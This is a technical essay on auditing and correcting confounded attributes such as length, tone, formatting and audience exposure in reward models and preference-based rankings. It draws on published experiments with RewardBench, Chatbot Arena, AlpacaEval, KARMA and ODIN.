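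Rewriting can also change more than the target. The instruction for length is to make the answer longer but "change *nothing* else", which is impossible to follow exactly because the extra words have to mean something. In the published example of vagueness, the vague answer is also a series of labelled points, so reward models that nearly always favor structure might have chosen it for its layout. The double rewrite can't correct for this because it removes only the changes that both rewrites share. Revel and colleagues checked their rewrites with a measure of similarity in meaning, which averaged about 0.96 out of 1, but two texts can have the same meaning and different formatting.

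To retrain the reward model, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 500 to 1,000 training pairs for each bias in which neither answer had that bias. They added the bias to the answer people had rejected and trained the model to score the edited answer below the preferred one. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its RewardBench score barely changed. The table shows clear improvements only for jargon and vagueness, since the intervals for the other three biases include zero.

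The small rises for structure and sycophancy are plausible, though the data don't establish them. The reward models already favored these features no more than people did, and in every new pair the edited answer was the rejected one. This training pushes against a feature whether or not the reward model overvalues it, so a developer needs to know how much people favor the feature before deciding to use the training.

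A developer can't edit popularity in this way, but can rewrite the features that accompany it, such as the cheerful tone of well-known authors, and see how the score changes.

### Text the reward model has not seen

All these measurements depend on which texts the developer tests. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five, which gives a measure of how much the model relied on having seen it:

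memorization = average probability of ranking the pair correctly after training on it − the same average without training on it.

They did this for two datasets of conversations between people and language models, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and COMMUNITY (137,000). They labelled every response for 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and sycophancy, and looked for features that predicted memorization.

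The reward models favored longer and more complex responses. They tended to rank a pair correctly without training on it when such a response had won, but often had to memorize pairs in which a short response had won. The most memorized pairs in PRISM included some whose winning response was a single word. The models also favored compliance with the user's request and had to memorize cases where people preferred a refusal.

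An audit on training pairs will underestimate how much the reward model depends on length, because the model has learned the training pairs where the shorter response was preferred. On new text, such as a policy's outputs, the model relies on its general preference for longer responses. The developer should audit the model on pairs kept out of training.

How the data was collected also mattered. The PRISM responses came from 21 language models, and which one wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of how well the reward model ranked a pair. The reward model never received the language model's name, so it presumably picked up differences in style. This is partly legitimate, since people generally preferred the language models it scored highest. But on unseen pairs it did much worse when a usually weaker language model had written the better response. A reward model might favor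 a popular forum author with a recognizable style in the same way, although this experiment had no human authors or audiences. In COMMUNITY, the reward models did poorly on unseen pairs from less educated users, nearly all of whom the dataset's creators had recruited in a separate second wave.

Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations. Each pair was missing from only five runs, so the estimates for single pairs are noisy. They used a small model of about one billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

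### Looking for biases nobody has named

A developer can test only the attributes someone has thought of, so some researchers have tried to automate the search for them. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that separate preferred from rejected answers in the labels, without using a reward model. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, apologetic refusals were the strongest sign of a preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. In the factual accuracy part, the labels correlated with section headings, and in the mathematics part they correlated more with a teacher-like opening than with correctness.

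A feature can be a strong predictor without being spurious. Refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request, so the makers of the safety labels may have intended them to favor refusals. The headings are more suspicious because they have no obvious connection with factual accuracy. Somebody still has to ask the causal questions about each feature on the list.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of responses scored by an open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and generated possible explanations for each difference in score. It filtered the explanations with counterfactual tests and merged those that passed into six candidate biases, including rewards for redundant elaboration, for polished or prestigious language and for putting numbers on uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data built from these candidates improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their performance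 on a general test.

Fifty pairs are enough to find common habits but not rare ones. Stating uncertainty as a number is often good practice, so a developer should ask people about it before training a model to stop doing it.

### An audit in seven steps

A developer can combine these methods in a fairly small audit, using only pairs that were kept out of the reward model's training.

1. **Check the attribute labels.** Have people label about 200 texts for sentiment, or whatever the attribute is, and compare their labels with the classifier's. Record the rate of agreement, separately for each type of request.
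2. **Predict the human labels from the attribute alone.** Record the AUC, with the AUC of a model that reads only the text beside it.
3. **Compare people and the reward model on natural pairs.** Use pairs in which one text has more of the attribute. Record how often people chose that text and the average probability that the reward model gave it.
4. **Rewrite the attribute in both directions.** Record the average difference in score between the two rewrites, and the average probability that the reward model gives to the version with more of the attribute.
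5. **Show the same rewrites to people.** Record how often they choose the version with more of the attribute, and how often they agree with one another. With 100 pairs the margin of error on the first figure is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5.
6. **Measure what else the rewriting changed.** Record the average change in length, formatting and every other attribute on the list. If one of them moved substantially, redo the rewrites before trusting the result of step 4.
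7. **Plant a false clue.** Add a meaningless mark to slightly more of the preferred texts than the rejected ones, retrain a small reward model and repeat the audit. Record the smallest difference in frequency that the audit detects.

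## Supplying the attribute as an input to the reward model

If an audit finds that a reward model attributes an effect of exposure to the text itself, the simplest remedy is to give the model each training text's exposure as an input, as in the worked example. Companies that run search and recommendation systems have long handled an item's position on the page this way. In the closest published experiment with a reward model, supplying the attribute mostly gave worse results than leaving it out, but the experiment's design makes it hard to tell why.

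### From a recorded attribute to a trained model

The reward model scores a text y given a prompt x and the attribute's value a. The developer can supply a as a text tag, such as "seen by about 2,000 people", which the model reads before y, or as a number. View counts vary enormously, so the developer would take the logarithm, rescale it and feed it in just before the output layer that computes the score.

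This choice affects what the model can learn. If the output layer is linear, the score is

r(x, y, a) = w·h(x, y) + v·a,

where h is the model's internal state after it has read the prompt and the text, and w and v are learned weights. Exposure can then add points to the score, but it can't change how many points a cheerful tone is worth. A tag allows for that, and so does a small nonlinear network between the number and the score. The drawback of a tag is that a policy may learn to write something similar in its own output, so the developer should remove any imitations before scoring.

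Training uses the usual loss, with each text's own value included:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁, a₁) − r(x, y₂, a₂)),

where y₁ is the preferred text.

Records of exposure usually have gaps. The developer can enter "unknown" for missing values, and also replace the true value with "unknown" in, say, a random tenth of the training pairs. Without the random replacement, "unknown" would appear only with particular kinds of text, such as posts from deleted accounts, and the model might learn to associate it with those posts.

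### Attributes that both texts share

Two answers to the same question usually have different exposure but come from the same community, and often from the same week. Suppose that the community's effect is additive, so that the score is f(x, y) + g(x, a). If both texts have the same a, the probability that text 1 wins is

σ(f(x, y₁) + g(x, a) − f(x, y₂) − g(x, a)) = σ(f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂)).

The community's effect cancels out, as the effect of a question's audience does when it benefits both answers equally. Supplying the community to a linear output layer would therefore change nothing.

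A shared attribute matters only if it changes the value of something in the text. Suppose a cheerful tone is worth 1 point on a hobby forum and −0.5 on a legal one. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two, with no way to distinguish them, will give tone a weight of about 0.25, which is wrong for both. A model given the community as an input can learn both weights. In practice a model can often infer the community from the question, so the label may add less than this example suggests. The date can similarly help the model learn that a slang term was welcome in 2015 and tiresome by 2020.

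Because g cancels during training, the model never learns the correct g, and its scores for different communities may differ by an arbitrary amount. This doesn't matter when a developer compares several outputs for one prompt with the community held fixed, but it does when the developer uses the scores to decide which of two prompts got the better answer.

The cancellation also depends on comparing texts in pairs. If each text instead has its own label, such as "successful" or "unsuccessful", the labels still reflect the community's average success rate, and the model can use it.

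### Choosing the value for new text

A policy's output has no audience yet, so the developer has to supply a value for the attribute before the reward model can score the output. If the attribute's effect is additive, any value works as long as every output gets the same one. If the effect isn't additive, the choice of value can matter a good deal.

Suppose a positive tone earns 1.0 point in popular threads, which make up 10% of the data, and 0.2 points elsewhere. Scoring every output as if it belonged to a popular thread makes a positive tone worth 1.0. Using an ordinary thread as the reference makes it worth 0.2. The developer can also score each output under both conditions and average the results in proportion to the data:

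0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

A policy trained with "popular" as the reference value would therefore get more than three times as much reward for cheerfulness as one trained with the average. A developer who picks "popular" because it seems to indicate quality could make the original problem worse.

The average also depends on its weights. Popular threads attract more answers, so a tenth of the threads might supply 60% of the preference pairs. Weighting by pairs instead of by threads would raise the result from 0.28 to 0.68. Neither weighting is inherently correct, and a developer whose policy will answer private questions might reasonably prefer the value for quiet threads to either average.

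Whatever the weights are, they have to be the same for every text. Estimating each output's likely exposure and supplying that would restore the confounding, however realistic it seems, because cheerful outputs would get higher estimates. In the worked example, it would put back the full 0.4 points per unit of tone that the developer was trying to remove.

Scoring new text with the attribute set to "unknown" can have the same effect. When exposure is hidden during training, a flexible model learns to use tone as a clue to exposure, because doing so improves its predictions. The "unknown" value is useful for incomplete training records, but new text should get a definite value.

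Averaging over five levels of exposure requires five scores for every output. A method that takes less computation is to draw one level at random for each prompt and use it for all the outputs being compared.

### Position and popularity in recommender systems

People click more on items at the top of a list, whether or not those items are the best. A model that predicts clicks can take an item's position as an input during training, but the position is unknown when the model ranks the items. *PAL* (2019) describes the usual solution, which is to supply a default position, and warns that different defaults may produce completely different recommendations.

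For example, suppose 10% of users click app A when it is at the top and 2% when it is in tenth place, while the figures for app B are 8% and 4%. The system ranks A first if the default position is the top, but B first if the default is tenth place. *Deep Position-wise Interaction Network for CTR Prediction* (2021) argues that the effect of position may depend on the user, the context and the item. *PAL* avoids choosing a default by estimating position's effect in a separate part of the model and leaving that part out when it makes recommendations. In a three-week live test, its click and conversion rates were 3% to 35% higher than those of the comparison systems.

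YouTube has used a related design, described in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), to correct for selection biases in users' feedback. According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), a small side model takes the video's position and the user's device as input, and the system combines its output with the main model's. *Mitigate Position Bias with Coupled Ranking Bias on CTR Prediction* (2024) groups this system with models that take position as a feature, and notes that such models usually get a default position when they serve users.

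Another precedent is closer to the present problem because it concerns popularity. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, treat popularity as a confounder with two effects: recommenders show popular items more often, and users tend to follow the crowd. They model a user's choice of an item as

match between user and item × popularity^γ,

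where γ sets the strength of popularity's effect. They train the model on pairs of items, one that the user chose and one that the user didn't, and use the logistic function of the difference between the two results. Each item enters with its own popularity, so this is essentially the conditioned loss given above.

After training, they average over popularity. Because popularity multiplies the match score, averaging scales every match score by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. They can therefore rank items by match score alone. In a second version, they put popularity back, using a forecast of each item's popularity. The table shows recall, the share of a user's later choices that appeared among the top 20 recommendations.

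| Dataset | Standard model without popularity | Popularity used in training, then averaged out | Forecast popularity put back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kwai (short videos) | 0.0054 | 0.0143 | 0.0288 |
| Douban (films) | 0.0274 | 0.0453 | 0.0565 |
| Tencent (short videos) | 0.0553 | 0.0715 | 0.1398 |

The improvement from averaging popularity out is encouraging because the model predicted choices better even without using popularity. The further improvement from putting popularity back is a poor guide for reward models. The test data consisted of users' later choices, which also depended on popularity, so a system that anticipates popularity will do well. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) similarly cites a finding that setting popularity to its average lowers a recommender's performance. But the developer of a reward model may want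 to accept worse predictions of votes to get a better judgement of the text.

Zhang and colleagues measured popularity by counting the same kind of choices that their model predicts, which resembles the mistake of supplying a text's final vote count. This can work for them because the total doesn't reveal *which* users like an item, so the model still has to learn individual tastes. A reward model for general approval has no comparable task left once it is given the total approval.

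Their model was also trained on the same items at several levels of popularity, because they calculated popularity separately for each period. The results were far worse when they gave each item a single figure for the whole dataset. They think the model couldn't properly learn popularity's effect from one value per item. A forum answer typically has only one record of its exposure, so a reward model has to learn the effect of exposure by comparing different answers.

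The idea is older than these systems. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) considers models used to set prices or decide eligibility. Rules often prohibit using race, gender or age in these models, but zip codes and credit scores correlate with them. If an analyst deletes race from the data, the model can attribute race's effect to zip code, just as a reward model can attribute the effect of exposure to a cheerful tone.

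Pope and Sydnor propose including the sensitive attribute when fitting the model, then averaging over it when making predictions. The weight on zip code then reflects only its predictive value with race held fixed, and an individual's own race doesn't affect the prediction. They argue that this can eliminate proxy effects while preserving more predictive accuracy than banning the contentious variables outright.

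### Community and posting time on Reddit

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) applied a similar procedure to a reward model for text, though their aim was to teach language models to judge when humour, empathy or restraint is appropriate, not to remove a confounder. They suspected that information about the community and posting time would help a reward model predict Reddit votes but make it less useful for teaching this judgement.

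Their dataset had about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment or post it replied to. They trained a language model with about one billion parameters to predict this label from the original post, the parent comment, other replies and the comment itself. A second version also received the community's name and the date and time of posting.

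The extra information raised the AUC on unseen comments from 0.750 to 0.772. Scott and Roberts then used each reward model to train two small policies, Falcon 1B and Pythia 1B. They tested the policies for recognition of humour, stereotyping, toxicity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Test | Before training | Reward without community and time | Reward with community and time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Falcon 1B | Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
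| Falcon 1B | Stereotyping (lower is better) | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
| Falcon 1B | Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon 1B | Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia 1B | Humour (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia 1B | Stereotyping (lower is better) | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| Pythia 1B | Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
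| Pythia 1B | Sycophancy (lower is better) | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

For Falcon, the reward model with the extra information gave worse results on all four tests. It left the policy more toxic and more sycophantic than before training. For Pythia, the extra information worsened results on humour and stereotyping but improved them on toxicity and sycophancy.

This is thin evidence against conditioning. The comparison covers two policies with about a billion parameters each and gives one figure per test, with no margin of error. The humour scores are all close to 0.5, roughly what guessing would achieve. Pythia's toxicity score of −0.018 is also odd, because every toxicity score in the main experiments is positive, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

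The rise in AUC also needs careful interpretation. Each comment had its own label, so the average success rate in a community didn't cancel as it would in pairs. If 70% of comments were rewarding in one community and 30% in another of equal size, a model given only the community would have an AUC of 0.70.

The 40% rule probably creates differences of this kind. A new Reddit comment starts with a score of 1. A reply to a comment with a score of 1 or 2 therefore counts as rewarding even if nobody votes for it, and a quiet community will have many such replies. Knowing the community would help a model predict these labels, but the labels carry little information about the replies.

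Scott and Roberts explain the policies' poor results by shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue instead of learning what its developers intended. Community and time predict votes on Reddit, so the reward model could use them and learn less about what makes a reply appropriate. *Linear-PAL* (2026) reports a similar problem in online shopping, where complex neural models overfitted to an item's position when it strongly affected clicks. These models ranked items worse despite predicting clicks accurately.

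Another possibility is that the developers didn't hold the attributes fixed when they trained the policies. Scott and Roberts don't state which communities and times they supplied during that training. The figures for the reward model without these inputs come from training on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat conversations that have no subreddit or Reddit posting time. If the comparison runs used the same conversations, the developers must have left the inputs empty or supplied values from elsewhere.

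Empty inputs would have been unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so its scores could have been unreliable. If the values varied between conversations, some of the reward would have depended on things the policy couldn't control, which makes learning noisier. That would fit the greater variability that Scott and Roberts report for Falcon. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the shortcut could have caused the damage even with the values held fixed.

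A fairly simple experiment could help separate the two explanations. A researcher could check how well each reward model ranks held-out comments from the same community and the same hour. If the model with the extra information ranks them worse, it has learned less about the text, as the shortcut explanation predicts. If it ranks them equally well, the next step would be to train new policies with the community and time held at one reference value.

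On either explanation, *KARMA* gives a clear reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy on votes. Votes were still an unreliable guide to quality when the metadata was left out. The reward model without metadata lowered scores on a truthfulness test for all six policies that Scott and Roberts trained on ordinary conversations.

### Why length and tone are harder

A developer can tag any new text as having been seen by 2,000 people, because nothing in the text contradicts the tag. But if the developer tags a 600-word answer as "100 words", the reward model can detect the mismatch. Every tag matched its text in training, so the model had no chance to learn how to score a mismatch, and the score it gives is essentially a guess.

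Even if the model handled the mismatch well, holding the tag at its reference value might not remove the effect of length. Suppose every additional 100 words raises a text's predicted score by 1 point. The model could derive the whole point from the tag, or 0.3 points from the tag and 0.7 from the text, since both carry the same information about length. These two models would make identical predictions on the training data. With the tag held fixed, though, the first model's scores would not rise with length, while the second's would still rise by 0.7 points per 100 words.

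The effect of exposure is easier to separate from that of tone because two equally cheerful answers can have different audiences, which gives the model some evidence about each effect. A sentiment score is more like length because the classifier computes it from the text, and a capable reward model can infer much the same information from that text.

The mismatch doesn't arise in a simple regression. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes how the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length by fitting a statistical model that predicts preferences from length and other factors, and then repeating the prediction with the length term removed. A reward model that reads the whole text has no single length term to remove unless its developer builds one.

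### Training on the same text under two prompts

Some researchers have instead tried putting length into the prompt as a request. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, first tested how much ordinary reward models depend on the prompt. They trained six on conversations from the OpenAssistant project. On held-out pairs, the models' choices matched people's preferences 56–64% of the time with the correct prompts, 58–65% when the researchers replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", and 56–64% with prompts from other conversations. Each change left at least 85% of the models' choices the same.

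The preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of these pairs, so a model could do as well as these did by always choosing the longer response. The models' scores also rose almost linearly with length, which suggests that they relied on it. Their identical choices under the wrong prompt don't prove this, because a badly written answer is bad whatever the question was.

To test quality separately from length, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, so that the preferred response was shorter in one version and longer in the other. On this set, most of the ordinary reward models scored no higher than 60%. They were also close to chance at telling which of two responses obeyed a length limit in the prompt, despite their sensitivity to length.

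One method is to add length limits to the prompts and train on pairs of responses as usual. Models trained this way quickly learned to recognize which response obeyed the limit, but learning this made them worse at judging the content. Their accuracy on the quality set rose at first, then fell, and ended up lower than that of the ordinary models.

Cai and colleagues' alternative is to keep the response the same and compare two prompts. Suppose people preferred a 150-word answer to the question "How do vaccines work?" The researchers make a second prompt by adding "Answer in 100 words or less", which the answer violates, and train the model to give the answer a higher score under the original prompt. For a rejected answer, they add a limit that it does satisfy and train the model to give it a higher score under the *new* prompt. The loss for these comparisons is

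−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x_violated, y_chosen)) − λ log σ(r(x_satisfied, y_rejected) − r(x, y_rejected)),

where λ sets the relative importance of the two parts. Both sides of each comparison contain the same response, so a general liking for long responses can't help the model get it right. It has to compare the response's length with the limit. Training only on violated limits would leave an easy way out, because the model could give a low score whenever the prompt mentioned a limit. The satisfied limits prevent this.

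The final reward model trains on these comparisons together with the original pairs. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Cai and colleagues report that it did better than ordinary reward models and other methods of removing length bias, across model families and sizes. According to Paper Notes, a site that summarizes research, accuracy on the quality set rose from 55.6% to 72.4% for a model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. ODIN, a method that gives length a separate output, reached 60.9%. Accuracy was 58.5% without the violated limits in training and 52.1% without the satisfied ones. These figures are second-hand, and GPT-4o wrote the test set.

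It isn't obvious why the method should reduce length bias when the prompt contains no limit. Suppose a reward model keeps its original bias but adds 1 point when a response satisfies a limit and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. This model gets all the new comparisons right, so the loss permits it, yet it favors longer answers to ordinary prompts as much as before. If the reported gains are sound, they must come from how neural networks learn from the mixture of data, which makes it harder to predict whether they would carry over to another attribute.

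Cai and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other spurious correlations. Tone is a reasonable candidate, since a prompt can ask for a neutral answer and a classifier can roughly check whether the response complies. Popularity doesn't fit the method, because the wording of a response can't satisfy or violate a requirement that 5,000 people have seen it.

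## Giving the attribute its own term or output

Instead of feeding the attribute into the part of the model that reads the text, a developer can give it a term of its own:

score = q(x, y) + βz,

where q depends only on the prompt and the text, z is the attribute, and β is the number of points that one unit of it is worth. Training fits both parts together with the usual loss. The developer then deletes βz and scores new text with q alone, so there is no reference value to choose. A reward model that mixes the attribute with its other inputs, as in *KARMA*, has no such term to delete. The drawback is the same as with a linear output layer: z has to be worth the same number of points whatever the text.

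### Residualizing with four answers

The table below uses a small least-squares example to show the effect of fitting the two parts together. Each worked example in an answer adds 1 vote, and every 100 viewers add 3 votes.

| Answer | Viewers (hundreds) | Examples | Votes | Examples minus average for that audience | Votes minus average for that audience |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
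| B | 1 | 2 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 11 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 13 | +1 | +1 |

A regression of votes on examples alone gives 2.5 votes per example, because the answers with more examples also had more viewers. A regression on both examples and viewers gives the correct values, 1 and 3.

The Frisch–Waugh theorem gives another way to get the same coefficient of 1. Answers with 100 viewers average 1 example and 4 votes, and answers with 300 viewers average 3 examples and 12 votes. Subtracting these averages (residualizing) leaves the last two columns, which match one for one.

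The examples need to be residualized. A developer might instead subtract the effect of exposure from the votes only, then train a reward model on the remainder. Here the model would estimate 0.5 votes per example, half the true value, because the average for each audience already includes votes that answers earned with their examples. Correcting the votes in advance therefore undervalues any good writing that tends to get a large audience. The theorem is exact only for least squares, so a developer using the logistic loss should fit both terms at once.

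### Rankings that control for style and tone

Public rankings of language models have used separate terms of this kind since 2024. Chatbot Arena's basic ranking fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes between two anonymous models, with one strength, θ, for each language model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group then behind the site, added terms for length and for three kinds of formatting: headers, bold text and lists. It measured each feature as

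(amount in answer A − amount in answer B) / (amount in A + amount in B),

then put the features on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort tone into five classes. The table shows the coefficients from both posts. A positive coefficient means that the feature was associated with winning.

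| Feature | Formatting only (2024) | Length and formatting (2024) | Length, formatting, tone and emojis (2025) | Tone and emojis only (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 | – |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 | – |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 | – |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 | 0.042 |
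| Positive tone | – | – | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | – | – | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length has the largest effect. It also explains most of the apparent effect of lists, whose coefficient falls by almost three quarters when the regression includes length. The coefficient for a very positive tone falls by about a third when the regression includes length and formatting, so part of the tone's apparent appeal came from the longer, more formatted answers it appeared in. Emojis have almost no effect of their own.

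When LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Opus rose to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for formatting, but to 14th when it controlled only for length, which suggests that Opus had lost more votes because of plain formatting than because of brevity. Adding controls for tone and emojis lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7.

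A single coefficient for each tone hides differences between requests. In the unadjusted votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat them 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that users had asked for the negativity, with prompts such as "Roast me".

Both posts warn that style may correlate with quality. For instance, working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. Chen and colleagues say that positive answers may similarly be better.

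The regression has some protection against this. Each language model has its own θ, so a model that is both cheerful and good doesn't by itself raise the coefficient on cheerfulness. As in the table of four answers, the coefficient depends on how much an answer differs from what one would expect of the models involved. But the same model may be cheerful when it can answer a question and apologetic when it can't. The tone terms would then reflect some real differences in quality, and the adjusted ranking would place cheerful models too low.

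Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies the method to votes from a chat application, where users occasionally compare their current model's answer with another model's. It controls for each answer's length, formatting and loading time. Of the attributes these rankings control for, loading time is the closest to exposure, because it is not part of the text.

Users tended to prefer answers that loaded more slowly. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of deeper thought, but says an unobserved confounder could also explain the result. The thinking itself could be that confounder. If a model answers some questions better because it spends longer on them, controlling for loading time removes part of a real improvement. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking dropped from 2nd to 7th when loading time was the only control, but came 3rd with all three controls.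 Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 1st to 4th, mainly because of its long answers.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval replaces the human voters with a language model. It gives 805 instructions to a tested model and a baseline model, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model that probability as

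σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(Δlength / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x).

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and s is the standard deviation of the differences in length. Because tanh levels off, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the tested model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

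The length control makes the benchmark harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the control and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Arena didn't yet control for length, so closer agreement with it would mean that GPT-4 Turbo had overvalued length more than people did, though people may have misjudged it too.

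The length term also created a new weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the shortened answers' losses to their length, so the adjusted win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% without the adjustment. A mild penalty on the size of the length coefficient φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

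Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects LLM preference verdicts through the amount of information in a response. They propose comparing answers of similar length instead. If they are right, a length term removes some of the credit a response gets for information that readers may want.

These methods rank language models and do not train policies. Each θ applies to a whole model, so it can't be used to score a new piece of text. A better ranking is also no evidence that a policy trained on adjusted scores would write better.

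### Separating quality from position on Reddit and Hacker News

*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) comes closer to what a developer needs because its model of votes estimates the quality of individual posts. Stoddard defines quality as the score a post would get if the site ranked posts at random and hid all signs of their popularity.

He recorded votes on Hacker News, a technology news site, and five Reddit communities every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. To see how much position mattered, he looked at Hacker News posts that entered the main ranking within 30 minutes of submission with exactly three upvotes. Whether a post started on the first page depended largely on which other posts were there at the time. Posts that started on the first page had a median final score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

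Stoddard's full model treats the number of votes in each ten-minute interval as a Poisson variable, the usual choice for counts, with mean

exp(quality of the post + effect of its position + β₁ × age + β₂ × log(current score)).

The age term accounts for fading interest in a post, and the last term accounts for the influence of the displayed score. Quality stays constant while the other three terms change, so the model can compare the same post at different positions and ages.

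He tested the method on the song downloads collected by Salganik and colleagues. Using only data from the eight worlds where participants saw download counts, he predicted how often people would download each song if the songs were shown in random order without counts. The predictions were about 10% too low but explained 80% of the variance. On Reddit and Hacker News, where the true quality is unknown, the model explained between 52% and 65% of the variance in held-out votes.

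The estimates for two Reddit communities, r/news and r/pics, absurdly implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. The score term seemed to have included the effect of those top positions, since Reddit uses scores to set positions and the two tend to rise together. Stoddard dropped the score term for both communities. The term had slightly improved the predictions, raising the explained variance on r/pics from 58% to 62%, so choosing a model by predictive accuracy would have meant keeping the wrong position effects.

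A developer could train a reward model on quality estimates of this kind instead of raw votes. The reward model would then not have to separate the effect of the text from the effect of position, because the vote model would already have estimated position's effect from repeated observations of the same posts. Stoddard did not do this, and it would have limits. An author's name stays the same throughout a post's life, so the quality estimate would still include the effect of the author's following. Posts that disappear quickly would have no estimate. Of about 5,000 submissions to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking.

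### When the quality term can read the attribute

Inside a reward model, q is a neural network that reads the whole text, so a separate term isolates the attribute much less reliably than it does in a ranking, where each language model has only a single number. If z is length, q can measure it too. As with the length tags in the previous section, the preference data then can't determine how much of the length effect is in the part that the developer deletes, so training needs a further constraint.

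Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, supply one by giving the reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Both outputs use the same internal state, but each has its own weights. Training combines three losses:

ranking loss = −log σ(r_Q(y₁) + r_L(y₁) − r_Q(y₂) − r_L(y₂)),

length loss = |correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length,

orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|,

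where y₁ is the preferred response, and w_Q and w_L are the weights of the two outputs. The ranking loss requires the sum of the outputs to predict people's choices. The length loss moves the effect of length into r_L, and the orthogonality loss encourages the two outputs to use different parts of the internal state. A quality output with all its weights at zero would satisfy both constraints, so the researchers normalize the weights to rule this out. They discard r_L before training the policy.

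The length loss settles the split, but it doesn't necessarily choose the right one. Suppose that the viewers column in the table of four answers is really length in hundreds of words. The votes then equal the number of examples plus 3 × length. The outputs

r_Q = examples − length and r_L = 4 × length

add up to the votes exactly, and r_Q has no correlation with length. But r_Q gives answers A and C the same score, −1, even though C has two more examples. It also takes off a point for every extra 100 words. A regression that holds length fixed would give one point per example and no penalty for words. Making a score uncorrelated with an attribute is therefore different from holding the attribute fixed, and it goes too far when good answers really do tend to be longer.

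In a test on OpenAssistant conversations with a seven-billion-parameter model, ODIN's r_Q had a correlation of −0.03 with length. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. ODIN was less accurate than the ordinary model when the longer response had won (82.4% versus 86.8%) and more accurate when the shorter one had won (45.4% versus 39.3%).

Those figures reveal a bias that the correlation misses. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary model picked it in about 78%, and that r_Q still picked it in about 73%. A likely reason is that the length loss measures correlation among preferred responses and, separately, among rejected ones, each time across many prompts. It never compares the two responses to the same prompt, so r_Q can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favor the longer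 of two answers to one question. (Part of the excess over 66% may also come from counting picks instead of probabilities.)

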